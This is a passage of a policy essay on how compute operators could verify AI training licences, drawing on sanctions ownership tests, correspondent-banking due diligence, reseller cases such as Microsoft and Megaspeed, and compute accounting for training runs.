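Suppose a businessman on all three sanctions lists sells his company to his former driver for £1. If the sale is genuine, the 50 Percent Rule no longer applies, because the businessman no longer owns any of the company. Under British law, the company is still frozen if it is reasonable to expect that he could get it to follow his wishes in most cases or in significant respects, even if he has never given the driver an order. British officials call this "hypothetical control".

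Britain is more lenient about shareholdings. A listed person has to own more than 50 percent of the shares or votes, so exactly half isn't enough by itself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *UK Russian sanctions updated guidance on ownership and control*, Britain also doesn't simply add up the shares of different listed people unless, for example, they have a joint arrangement. A company in which two listed people each own 30 percent would be blocked in the United States but not necessarily in Britain.

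In October 2025, the EU added definitions of ownership and control to its main asset-freezing law on Russia. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2037* (2025), owning a company means having 50 percent or more of it, or a majority interest in it. The regulation's non-exhaustive list of eight forms of control includes the power to appoint most of the board, the right to use all or part of the company's assets, and guaranteeing its debts.

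Control tests catch arrangements like the £1 sale, but firms find them hard to apply. *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026), from OFSI, the British counterpart of OFAC, reports that firms often don't know what evidence they should reasonably look for. OFSI received 42 responses. According to Global Sanctions' *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (2026), respondents had most trouble with the Russia sanctions, and with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts.

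Governments also find it hard to decide who is behind a company. Lithuania froze the assets of an electricity importer, Inter Rao Lietuva, because the Russian energy company Inter Rao indirectly owned 51 percent of it. The listed party was President Putin, not Inter Rao. Lithuania argued that he controlled the importer because the Russian state indirectly owned Inter Rao's main shareholders.

The European Court of Justice held that a mere "link" with a listed person isn't enough. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026) reports that the authority needs "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence of ownership or control. The nature of the Russian political system is relevant context but isn't sufficient evidence by itself. The Lithuanian court still has to decide whether the authority had enough evidence.

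An AI licence would need to establish something closer to control than to ownership, because the danger of a training run depends on who gives the orders. But a compute operator has less power to investigate than the Lithuanian government, and it would have to reach an answer within days.

### Finding the owners

Anyone applying these tests first needs to know who the owners are. Since 2018, US rules on customer due diligence have required banks to identify each person who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. These rules don't apply to compute operators.

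A bank has to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company, but the company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent. If three blocked persons each own 20 percent, the company is blocked because their combined share is 60 percent. A bank that asked only for owners of 25 percent or more could miss all three.

A government register of company owners could help, but the American one covers very little. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. A new Delaware company set up to hide a developer would therefore not have to report who owns it.

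Britain's register is broader, covering people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or have significant influence or control, according to the UK government's *Register of people with significant control*. An operator could check a British customer's answers against it, but would miss a false answer if the register contained the same false information.

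*Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports a field experiment that provides the best-known evidence on how easily owners can hide. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should find out who those clients are. To test whether they do, the researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in more than 180 countries, and randomly varied the supposed client's nationality and line of business.

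In 48 percent of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling a firm about the rules made it no more likely to follow them.

The experiment is more than ten years old, and some countries have tightened their rules since. It measured only what firms wrote in emails, and some might have asked for documents later, before completing the work. But a client who wants to stay anonymous needs only one careless firm. If each firm that replies has a 52 percent chance of asking for proper identification, and the firms act independently, a client who gets five replies has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one firm that doesn't ask.

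A compute operator that receives a $144 million order can at least insist on meeting the customer's owners and seeing their documents, and can turn the customer down if it can't confirm their answers. A false owner with real documents would be harder to catch.

### The Commerce Department's affiliates rule

The Commerce Department's Entity List used to apply only to the companies named on it, so a seller could generally treat a listed company's unlisted subsidiary as a separate customer. On 29 September 2025, BIS changed this with the affiliates rule, which it modelled on OFAC's 50 Percent Rule.

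The affiliates rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own at least half of, directly or indirectly. If one company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a foreign company and another owns 20 percent, the foreign company is covered. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule doesn't cover companies in the United States, or foreign companies that listed parties control without owning at least half.

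The change made the published lists much less useful on their own. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) reports that the Entity List and a related military list together name more than 3,000 parties. It estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted companies to "well into the tens of thousands". Exporters would have to identify most of these companies themselves.

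The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, when China agreed to suspend its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended their trade truce. BIS hasn't publicly given a substantive reason for the extension or indicated whether it will change the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

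The US government paused this ownership rule as part of a trade deal, although the companies it covered had the same owners as before. An ownership rule for AI licences could be suspended in the same way, so an international licensing agreement would need to make it hard for one member to suspend the ownership test on its own.

Another part of the affiliates rule would be worth copying. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer but doesn't know how much, it has to find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies. A compute operator under a similar rule couldn't use unclear ownership records as a reason to go ahead.

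Law firms disagree about whether this duty applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring thinks it does, but that is hard to reconcile with BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025), which suspended all the changes the affiliates rule had made to the export regulations.

### Headquarters and parent companies

The Remote Access Rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on a list of names. If a Shenzhen group owns 70 percent of a company in Singapore, the rule covers that company even if both are obscure.

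The result is less clear if the Shenzhen group owns 40 percent and three founders in Singapore own 20 percent each. The Singapore company may then have no Chinese parent. But BIS expects data centers to check for Chinese ownership or control, and Jones Day describes the licence requirement itself as covering customers "owned or controlled by" people or companies in a listed country. On that reading, the company might need a licence if the 40 percent owner could appoint most of the board. An operator would want BIS to settle this before signing a contract.

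The EU already uses sanctions to restrict rented computing power. Since 25 November 2025, it has restricted the supply of high-performance computing services, including access to AI chips, to the Russian government and Russian entities, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU adopts 19th sanctions package against Russia* (2025). It also restricts their access to AI models and model-training platforms. Like the American rule, these measures depend on who the customer is.

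### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how little an ownership search can turn up. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in November 2026. According to business filings described in The Standard's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report, Megaspeed is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023, and both companies list the same two officers. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

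The filings that Reuters describes show who owns Megaspeed but not who owns Swiftdata. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) calls Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, its "controlling shareholder". The filings, as Reuters describes them, do not confirm this.

It is also unclear when she stopped running the company. The Standard cites media reports that she stopped being managing director in late 2023. But US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left in August 2025. If all these accounts are right, someone who looked only at the reported change of managing director would have wrongly concluded that she no longer ran the company.

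US authorities suspect Megaspeed helped Chinese companies access restricted Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The authorities have disclosed no charges and have not established that any diversion took place, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

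The US Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List without proof of a crime. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the department listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of a risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. The six include Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* (2026).

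Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had investigated Huang and released her because they had no basis for further prosecution (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

Before the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a seller that checked the company's name and its immediate parent would have found two unlisted companies in Singapore. Nvidia nevertheless put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce had asked it for records and about 17 months before the listing.

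The affiliates rule wouldn't have filled the gap. Neither Megaspeed nor Swiftdata was on the Entity List, so there was no known listed owner to start from. Even after a company is listed, the rule extends the restrictions only to companies it owns. If Commerce had listed Megaspeed alone with the rule in force, the restrictions would have automatically covered Megaspeed's majority-owned foreign subsidiaries, but not Swiftdata.

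Complete ownership records might not have settled the main suspicion either. Megaspeed rents out chips, and the authorities want to know who used them. A company with respectable owners can still provide computing power to somebody who shouldn't have it.

### Four parties behind one run

Suppose an Irish company signs a contract with a Norwegian operator for 50,000 chips, and an investment fund in Abu Dhabi pays the bill. Engineers at a Canadian laboratory write the training code and decide when to start, change or stop the run. When the run ends, a company in Singapore receives the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

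If none of the four parties owns any part of another, an ownership search on the Irish company would find its Irish owners but not the other three. Even if every document were accurate, the operator wouldn't know who was building the model or who would end up with it.

An arrangement like this can be honest. A government may pay a university to train a model for public use, or a bank may hire an AI company to build one for it. The licence should therefore allow different parties to fill the four roles, but it should make clear who fills each one.

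Whether the Remote Access Rule applies already depends on more than who signs the contract. The rule covers customers that train models for a Chinese company and customers that provide models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So the Irish company's order in the example could fall under the rule if the weights were going to Shenzhen.

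The Canadian laboratory would be the best holder for an AI licence because it makes the decisions that affect safety during the run and can stop the run if something goes wrong. If the Irish company held the licence, it could replace the laboratory with a less careful one and still show the operator a valid licence.

The licence should also name the Singapore company and bind it to conditions on storing, using and passing on the weights. These conditions would matter more after the run, when the operator is no longer involved. The issuing authority would have to enforce them, so it would need legal power over the Singapore company under its own law or the international agreement.

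The Irish company has a smaller role. It should promise that only the named laboratory will use the chips and that it will report any change. The fund in Abu Dhabi would normally need only a sanctions check, because paying for a run doesn't by itself give anyone power over the model. If its funding agreement lets it choose the training data or claim a copy of the weights, the licence should also name it in that role.

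### What an operator could ask for

An operator could ask for different evidence about each of the four parties.

| Party | Evidence | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the contract | Company records, owners' identity documents | An owner who acts for somebody else |
| Pays | Name on the bank account, funding agreement | A private promise to repay the payer |
| Directs the run | Development contract, names and employers of people with administrator access | Engineers who take instructions from outside |
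| Receives the weights | Contract terms on the model, owner of the storage account | Copies made later |

The operator can get some of this evidence from its own systems. It controls the accounts that can start and stop jobs, so it can require a named person for each account and ask where that person works. If the licence names a Canadian laboratory and every administrator works for a different company in Dubai, the operator has a good reason to stop the order and ask why.

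Following the weights would be harder. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transmit in less than half an hour. A customer with 50,000 chips would probably move that much data for many other reasons, and the operator may be unable to read encrypted files. So the operator could confirm where the contract requires the model to be sent, but it couldn't be sure that no copy went elsewhere.

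Contracts can help when technical checks fail. Katten recommends that data centers get written statements from customers about what they will use the chips for, including any training, and reserve the right to audit and suspend those customers. A customer who lied could still do the run, but the false statement would give the operator grounds to end the contract and give the authorities evidence of deception.

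The British experience suggests that the law should give operators a short list of facts to check, which might include who can stop the training run, who chooses the data, who has a right to the weights, and who bears the loss if the run fails. A general duty to find out who has "significant influence" over a run would leave operators as unsure as the firms that complained to OFSI.

A dishonest developer could arrange its contracts to fit such a list. The authority should therefore keep a broader control test for its own investigations, since it could demand documents from all four parties and an operator couldn't. An operator with doubts it couldn't resolve could hold the order and send the evidence to the authority, which would then decide. The developer could appeal if the evidence showed only a link.

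Ownership records would still be useful for finding split orders. If one person owns three new companies that each order 50,000 chip-days, the operator should treat them as one customer and ask for a licence, because the total of 150,000 is over the 116,000 limit. If the person has put a different friend's name on each company, the operator would have to find another link between them, such as a shared administrator, a common bank account or the same training code.

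## How far must checks reach when the customer resells the service?

An operator can identify a customer, check its owners and look up its licence, and still not know who is using its chips, because the customer may be renting them out. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, since they often move money for another bank's customers.

### One payment through three banks

Suppose a furniture maker in Tunis owes a timber exporter in Chile $60,000. The furniture maker's bank in Tunis and the exporter's bank in Santiago both keep dollar accounts at the same bank in New York. These are correspondent accounts, which banks hold at other banks to make payments for their own customers. The New York bank is the correspondent, and the banks in Tunis and Santiago are its respondents.

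The Tunis bank takes $60,000 from the furniture maker and sends a message to New York. The New York bank moves the same amount from the Tunis bank's account to the Santiago bank's account, and the Santiago bank pays the exporter.

| Bank | What it knows about the furniture maker | What it knows about the exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Tunis | Identity, owners, past payments | Name and address on the invoice |
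| New York | Name and address in the message | Name and address in the message |
| Santiago | Name and address in the message | Identity, owners, past payments |

American sanctions law binds the New York bank most directly, but that bank knows the least about the two companies. It can compare both names with the SDN List, but if the Tunis bank left out a name or gave a false one, the New York bank may have no way of noticing.

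### What the New York bank has to find out

Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and the Treasury regulation that implements it, require US banks to assess the money-laundering risk of each foreign bank that has an account with them. The US banks consider the foreign bank's business and record, the expected use of the account, and how well the foreign bank's home country supervises it.

A US bank must run extra checks on some foreign banks, including those with offshore licences, which bar them from serving people in the country that issued the licence. The US bank must find out whether the foreign bank provides accounts to other foreign banks. If the foreign bank's shares aren't publicly traded, the US bank must also identify its main owners.

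The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has similar requirements in its Recommendation 13. According to FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016), the correspondent should learn what kinds of customers the respondent will serve through the account, assess the respondent's controls, and confirm that those controls are independently audited. The correspondent's senior managers have to approve each new cross-border relationship. For a riskier respondent, the correspondent might interview the compliance officers or visit the bank.

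FATF suggests the Wolfsberg Group's questionnaire as a possible starting point. It includes questions about a bank's sanctions screening and whether other banks use its accounts. The group considers the risk generally higher when a respondent bank uses the relationship to serve its own customers.

Under several sanctions programs, OFAC can also forbid US banks to keep a correspondent account for a foreign bank, or allow the account only under strict conditions. It publishes a separate list of these foreign banks, so a bank can lose its dollar accounts without being on the SDN List. A government could similarly publish a list of resellers that no compute operator may supply.

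### Banks that use another bank's account

Now suppose the furniture maker banks with a small rural bank that has no account in New York and sends its dollar payments through the Tunis bank. This is called a nested relationship. Unless somebody tells the New York bank about it, it may think all the payments come from the Tunis bank's own customers.

FATF accepts nested relationships if the Tunis bank discloses them, makes clear where the nested banks do business, and includes every party in its payment messages. The New York bank should also have ways to detect undisclosed nested banks, for instance by noticing a sudden rise in payments from a region where the Tunis bank has no branches.

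FATF asks more of the correspondent when the respondent's customers can use the account directly, for example by writing cheques on it. For these "payable-through" accounts, the correspondent must be able to identify the ultimate user. It must also be satisfied that the respondent has checked these customers and will hand over the information on request.

Renting chips through a reseller can resemble a payable-through account more than an ordinary correspondent payment, because the reseller's customer may use the operator's machines directly. An operator following the banking standard would therefore want to know who that customer is, at least for large jobs.

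### Names removed from payment messages

For years, some banks hid sanctioned customers' names from their correspondent banks. In January 2009 the British bank Lloyds TSB agreed to forfeit $350 million after accepting responsibility for removing details of Iranian, Sudanese and other sanctioned customers from payment messages so that filters at American banks wouldn't catch them. Prosecutors call this "stripping". BNP Paribas, which pleaded guilty in a much larger case in 2014, had also left out sanctioned parties' names.

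Banks could hide names without altering a message. The Tunis bank could send the full payment details straight to the Santiago bank and send the New York bank a separate message containing only an instruction to move $60,000 between the two. This message, called an MT 202, didn't have to name the furniture maker or the exporter. Banks often used this method for ordinary commercial reasons, but it left the New York bank with no customer names to screen.

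In November 2009 SWIFT introduced a version of its MT 202 message, the MT 202 COV, which must carry the underlying customers' details. The newer ISO 20022 format also has fields for an "ultimate debtor" and an "ultimate creditor", for when one party pays or collects on behalf of another.

These changes help when banks fill in the fields honestly. A bank can still send an ordinary MT 202 when it should have used the new version, and a complete message can name a company that is only a stand-in. Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) describes the A7 Network, which OFAC sanctioned on 1 October 2026. According to FinCEN, a customer gives the network its trade documents, and the network assigns another company to appear as the buyer or payer. The bank then sees a real, registered company in the message, but not the customer that benefits from the payment.

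### Must a seller know its customer's customers?

Under FATF's guidance, there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" that a correspondent bank carry out due diligence on its respondent's customers. If the New York bank sees an unusual payment, it can ask the Tunis bank about the furniture maker's owners, the furniture maker's source of funds or the reason for the payment. It usually asks after the payment has gone through.

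FATF issued the guidance partly because banks were closing accounts. In a report on correspondent banking, the Bank for International Settlements (owned by central banks and unrelated to the US export agency BIS) found that banks were ending relationships in large part because they were unsure how well they had to know their customers' customers. Banks had also cut services to respondents that didn't bring in enough business to cover the cost of compliance.

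The Remote Access Rule seems to require more, since chip sellers are expected to hold evidence of the checks a data center runs on its own customers. The National Law Review article on the 758-chip threshold describes this due diligence as "two layers deep".

The two approaches are fairly similar in that neither requires the supplier to repeat the checks on every one of its customer's customers. FATF wants a correspondent to assess a respondent's controls, and BIS wants a chip seller to obtain information about a data center's controls.

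But a correspondent can usually rely to some extent on the respondent's own regulator. FATF's standards require countries to supervise their banks, and the correspondent has to consider how good that supervision is. A foreign data center may have no regulator that examines its customer checks, so the chip seller may have to rely only on the data center's own statements and the documents it provides.

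The chip seller also has to check further down the chain, because the rule covers customers that train models for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule is likely to be "onerous" in practice, partly for this reason. The law firm thinks data centers may have to amend their contracts with customers, and those customers may have to do the same with their own.

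Resale also makes it harder to count chips. Suppose a Norwegian data center rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company, and a reseller in the same building rents another 400 to a different Chinese company without telling the data center. If the two rentals count together, the total of 800 is over the threshold, but the data center knows only about its own 400. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule is unclear on whether operators must add up the chips rented to separate customers.

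Some data center operators should have expected questions about resale before November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned operators outside the United States that they might be liable for sanctioned users who reached their facilities through tenants or sub-tenants.

### When a reseller won't answer

The Remote Access Rule's red flag for data centers that won't answer resembles earlier advice on chip buyers from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's list of warning signs for advanced chips includes a customer that refuses to disclose where its headquarters or ultimate parent is. Similarly, FATF says that if a respondent bank doesn't answer a request about a payment in time, the correspondent bank may suspect that the respondent can't manage its risks, and may report the payment as suspicious.

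A reseller can have an honest reason for refusing to name its customers. Its supplier may also rent chips directly to the public and could use the names to approach those customers itself. Privacy law or a contract may also forbid the reseller from sharing the names.

The operator and the reseller may be able to settle this without a customer list. The reseller could give the operator its written procedures and an independent auditor's report on whether it follows them, and agree to name a customer if the operator had questions about a particular job. This is close to what FATF recommends for banks, and it makes the duty seem workable for a reseller with a few large customers. If a reseller refused even these terms, the operator would find it hard to trust it with 50,000 chips.

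Auditing would be less workable for a small reseller with thousands of customers, since an audit might cost more than the operator earned from the contract. The operator might then drop the reseller, as banks have dropped small respondent banks, and the reseller's customers might move to an operator that made fewer checks.

### Microsoft's resellers

Microsoft's settlement in April 2023 is a useful example because the company sold software through other companies but kept serving the people who used it. OFAC (2023) found 1,339 apparent violations, worth about $12.1 million, between July 2012 and April 2019. Of these, 1,252 concerned sanctions related to Russia and Ukraine. More than 100 blocked parties benefited, including major Russian companies.

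In Russia, Microsoft's staff helped find customers and negotiate bulk agreements, while a reseller agreed the final price and signed the supply contract. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller, and the reseller billed the customer. The customer then downloaded the software and activated it with a product key, a process that relied partly on Microsoft's servers in the United States.

OFAC blamed the violations partly on missing or inaccurate information about the final customers. In some sales programs, Microsoft didn't get this information from resellers or in any other way. But some Microsoft employees in Russia also appear to have hidden customers' names. After screening rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned oil and gas company, employees arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym.

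Better information from resellers would have prevented only some of the violations. Resellers sometimes named the customer, but Microsoft's systems failed to combine the names, addresses and tax numbers in its different databases. Its screening also missed companies owned by listed parties. It missed listed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters too, which many customers in Russia and China used.

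Microsoft paid OFAC about $2.98 million. This was far below the legal maximum of about $405 million, for much the same reasons as in Amazon's case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) announced a related export-control penalty on the same day.

Microsoft disabled the blocked customers' product keys and used fewer resellers in Russia. It also began to review the final customer before signing service contracts there, then stopped new sales in the country in 2022. It now screens customer data continuously, not only at each transaction.

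OFAC advised companies to have "sufficient visibility" into end users when selling through resellers, particularly if they keep providing services after the first sale. A compute operator provides a service for as long as the job runs, so it would have an even harder time than Microsoft did arguing that the user was only the reseller's customer.

### Who should check an AI licence?

Suppose a Norwegian operator rents 50,000 chips to a Dutch reseller, and a developer in Brazil wants 20,000 of them for 60 days. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, so the developer needs a licence.

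The Norwegian operator could check the licence itself. It knows where the chips are and how many the Dutch reseller has rented, but it has no contract with the developer and would have to get the documents through the reseller. If the Dutch reseller had rented the chips to a second reseller, the operator would depend on both to identify the developer.

The operator could instead rely on the Dutch reseller's check. FATF describes a similar arrangement for banks that rely on another bank's due diligence. The other bank must be regulated and hand over copies of its records without delay, and the bank that relies on it remains responsible for the result. Chip resellers could meet these conditions only if governments began to regulate them. Until then, a careless reseller could sell to unlicensed developers for months before an auditor noticed.

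A third possibility is to attach the licence number to the job, just as a payment carries the payer's name. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines a customer as someone who contracts with a cloud provider for an account, who may not be the person using the chips. A number attached to the job would still reach the operator after several resales. The operator would then check the authority's register to see whether the licence covered the job before releasing the chips.

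The register could keep the developer's name from the operator, which would protect the reseller's business. An American operator would then need some other assurance that the developer wasn't on the SDN List.

The history of stripping suggests that a dishonest reseller might leave the number off and describe the job as inference, or split one job into several that seem too small to need a number. If the reseller uses its own software to assign work to chips, the operator may see 50,000 busy chips without knowing where one job ends and another begins. The operator could treat all 50,000 as one job until the reseller accounts for them.

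The reseller could also attach another developer's licence number. To catch this, the authority could send each licence holder a regular statement of the computation recorded under its licence. An honest holder would notice a run it hadn't ordered, much as a cardholder notices a stranger's purchase. The statement wouldn't help if the holder had lent its number to the developer that ordered the run.

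US banks have to pass on payer data only for transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020 American regulators proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, but Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn the plan. A licence number would likewise be needed only for jobs that might cross 10^25 FLOP, so most people who rent chips through a reseller would never have to provide one.

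The travelling number seems the best of these options, provided that the operator looks it up and the reseller stays responsible for identifying the developer and describing the job truthfully. The operator and the reseller would then each check what they are best placed to know.

Small resellers could have simpler duties. If an operator limited a reseller to 1,000 chips, a frontier training run on them would take most of a year, so the operator might reasonably ask for less than a full audit. A developer could still combine chips from several small resellers. If those chips were all in one operator's data centers, they would have to exchange data over its network, and the operator would be more likely to notice than any of the resellers.

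## A payment is one event and a training run lasts for weeks, so when is the check made?

The pump dealer's bank still held the $80,000 while an employee looked into the alert, so the payment to the shipping company waited for as long as the review took. A compute operator can hold an order in the same way until it assigns the chips. But once a job is running, no single moment separates permitted work from forbidden work. A cluster of 50,000 chips passes 10^25 FLOP during the sixth day, and the chips do the same thing before and after that point.

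A law that required a licence only once a run crossed the threshold would be easy to exploit. A developer could train to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP without a licence and have a model almost as capable as those the law covers. The requirement should therefore apply from the first day of any run that the developer expects to cross the threshold. The operator would still have to count the compute used, because some developers will lie about their plans and others will change them.

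### Counting the computation

Heim and colleagues call this counting "compute accounting". In its simplest form, it multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The operator knows the number of chips and the time from its billing records, and the peak speed from the manufacturer. It has to measure or assume utilisation, the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work.

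An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (The figure of 1,979 trillion in an earlier section was for 8-bit operations, which are half as long.) At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s manage:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed they need about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold for training runs in the revoked 2023 US executive order on AI. The table gives the same calculation for smaller clusters and for both thresholds.

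| H100s at 40 percent utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 6 days | 59 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 758 | 386 days | 10.6 years |

An operator can make a theoretical estimate of a customer's compute use from the number and type of chips the customer has and how long it has had them. Customers can hardly falsify this estimate, because the operator keeps the records. The operator can also make an empirical estimate from measurements such as the chips' activity counters, memory traffic, or electricity use.

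An estimate based on full capacity can put a customer over a threshold when measured use puts them under it. At full capacity, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, which is over the lower threshold. If the operator measures 40 percent utilisation, the customer has used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or half the threshold. This total is an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have trained several.

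### Capacity held and computation used

The last row of the table shows the amount of hardware at which the Remote Access Rule starts to require a licence. That rule limits how much computing capacity a customer holds, whereas an AI licence would limit how much computation the customer uses.

A capacity limit is much easier to check than a limit on computation. The operator compares one number with the limit when it assigns the chips, and the customer can't cross the limit unless the operator assigns it more chips. But the limit applies equally to a company that only answers doctors' questions. A limit on computation can exempt that company, but the operator then has to count computation continuously and know something about what the chips are doing.

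Some researchers would use both. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends pairing rules on AI models with a duty to register any cluster above a certain speed or amount of memory. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) would monitor both a customer's total compute use and its rate of use. They would set the rate threshold low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, and they expect the state of the art to have moved on by then.

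How well this works depends on the threshold. A developer would need about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilisation to spread 10^26 FLOP over three years, but only about 270 to spread 10^25, and many ordinary companies rent that many. At the lower threshold, the operator should therefore question a customer who exceeds the rate rather than refuse them.

### When to check

This section returns to the order for 50,000 chips for 60 days, assuming the chips are H100s and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The operator could check the licence at several points.

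The compute operator could check when the two sides sign the contract. Nobody has used any chips by then, and there may be months to sort out a problem. But a licence that is valid in March may not be valid in June, when the cluster is ready. Many customers also rent chips on demand, by the hour or even the second, and never sign a contract for a particular job.

The operator could check again when it allocates the cluster, just before the developer gets access. This is the closest match to a bank holding a payment, because the operator can still refuse before any training has started. If the law required only one check, it should be this one. It would not help with a customer that lies about the job or changes its plans afterwards.

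A check at a set fraction of the threshold, say half, would catch some of those customers, but it works better for slow jobs than for fast ones. A customer with 4,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation reaches half the threshold on day 37 and the full threshold 37 days later, which leaves the operator plenty of time to ask questions. The customer with 50,000 reaches half in three days and crosses the threshold three days after that. If that customer ran at full utilisation, the operator would have only about 28 hours between the check and the threshold.

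Basing the warning on the time left would be better. The operator's software could raise an alert whenever a customer could cross the threshold within 14 days by running at full speed. The 50,000-chip order would set off the alert at once, and the 4,000-chip customer would do so on about day 38. The same alert could warn licensed developers when they neared their licence's compute ceiling.

A daily check would compare every large customer with the licence register and the sanctions lists. If the authority withdrew a licence just after one day's check, the 50,000 chips could perform another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold, before the next check. Looking up a few dozen licence numbers takes very little work, so an operator could do it every hour.

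The operator knows a licence's expiry date in advance and can schedule the training run to pause that day unless the developer renews. A withdrawal comes without warning, so the authority should send operators a notice and require them to confirm that they have acted on it. The regular checks would then be a precaution against a lost notice.

### Daily checks on bank customers

Banks already do some screening on a schedule, comparing existing customers with new versions of the sanctions lists. For one kind of payment, the EU has made scheduled screening the main check.

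The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, covers euro transfers that arrive within seconds. Its screening rule, which appears in Better Regulation's *Article 5d Screening of PSUs by PSPs that offer instant credit transfers* (2024), requires banks and other payment companies that offer these transfers to check whether any of their customers are under EU financial sanctions. They must do this immediately after new or amended sanctions take effect, and at least once every calendar day.

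Under the EU rules, banks screen their customers instead of each separate payment, according to Mondaq's *What Is The Impact Of The New EU Instant Payments Regulation*. One aim was to stop false matches from holding up payments, as JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* explains. The sender's and recipient's banks each check their own customer, so neither has to examine the other's while the payment is moving.

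Each bank therefore depends on the other's work. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a bank that skips its checks has to compensate any other bank in the payment that gets a sanctions penalty as a result. A similar rule would be useful between a compute operator and a reseller that was supposed to identify the developer.

The EU could drop the check on each payment because this kind of sanction depends on who the customer is. The same approach would suit the parts of an AI licence that concern status, such as whether the authority has withdrawn it. But the operator would still have to look at the job itself to find out how much computation a licensed developer had used since yesterday, or whether the developer was still training the model named on the licence.

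### What is left when a run stops

Heim and colleagues describe several ways an operator can act against a customer that breaks the rules. It can slow the job down, take away some of the chips, shut the job off or close the account. All of these are technically easy because the operator controls the machines, but none has the same effect as blocking a payment.

When a bank blocks $80,000, the money stays in the blocked account and the dealer can't spend it through another bank. A developer whose training job is stopped can continue elsewhere, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let the job restart after a breakdown. If a developer saves one every hour and the operator stops the job on day 50 of 60, the developer loses at most an hour's work and can take the last checkpoint to another operator for the remaining ten days.

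Suppose one operator stops an unlicensed job at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer takes it to a second operator for the remaining 2 × 10^24. The second operator receives an order for only a fifth of the threshold, so it might not notice anything unusual and has no reason to ask for a licence. To prevent this, every large order should state whether the job starts from an existing model and how much computation has already gone into that model. The authority should also keep a record of stopped runs, which operators could search before they accept a job.

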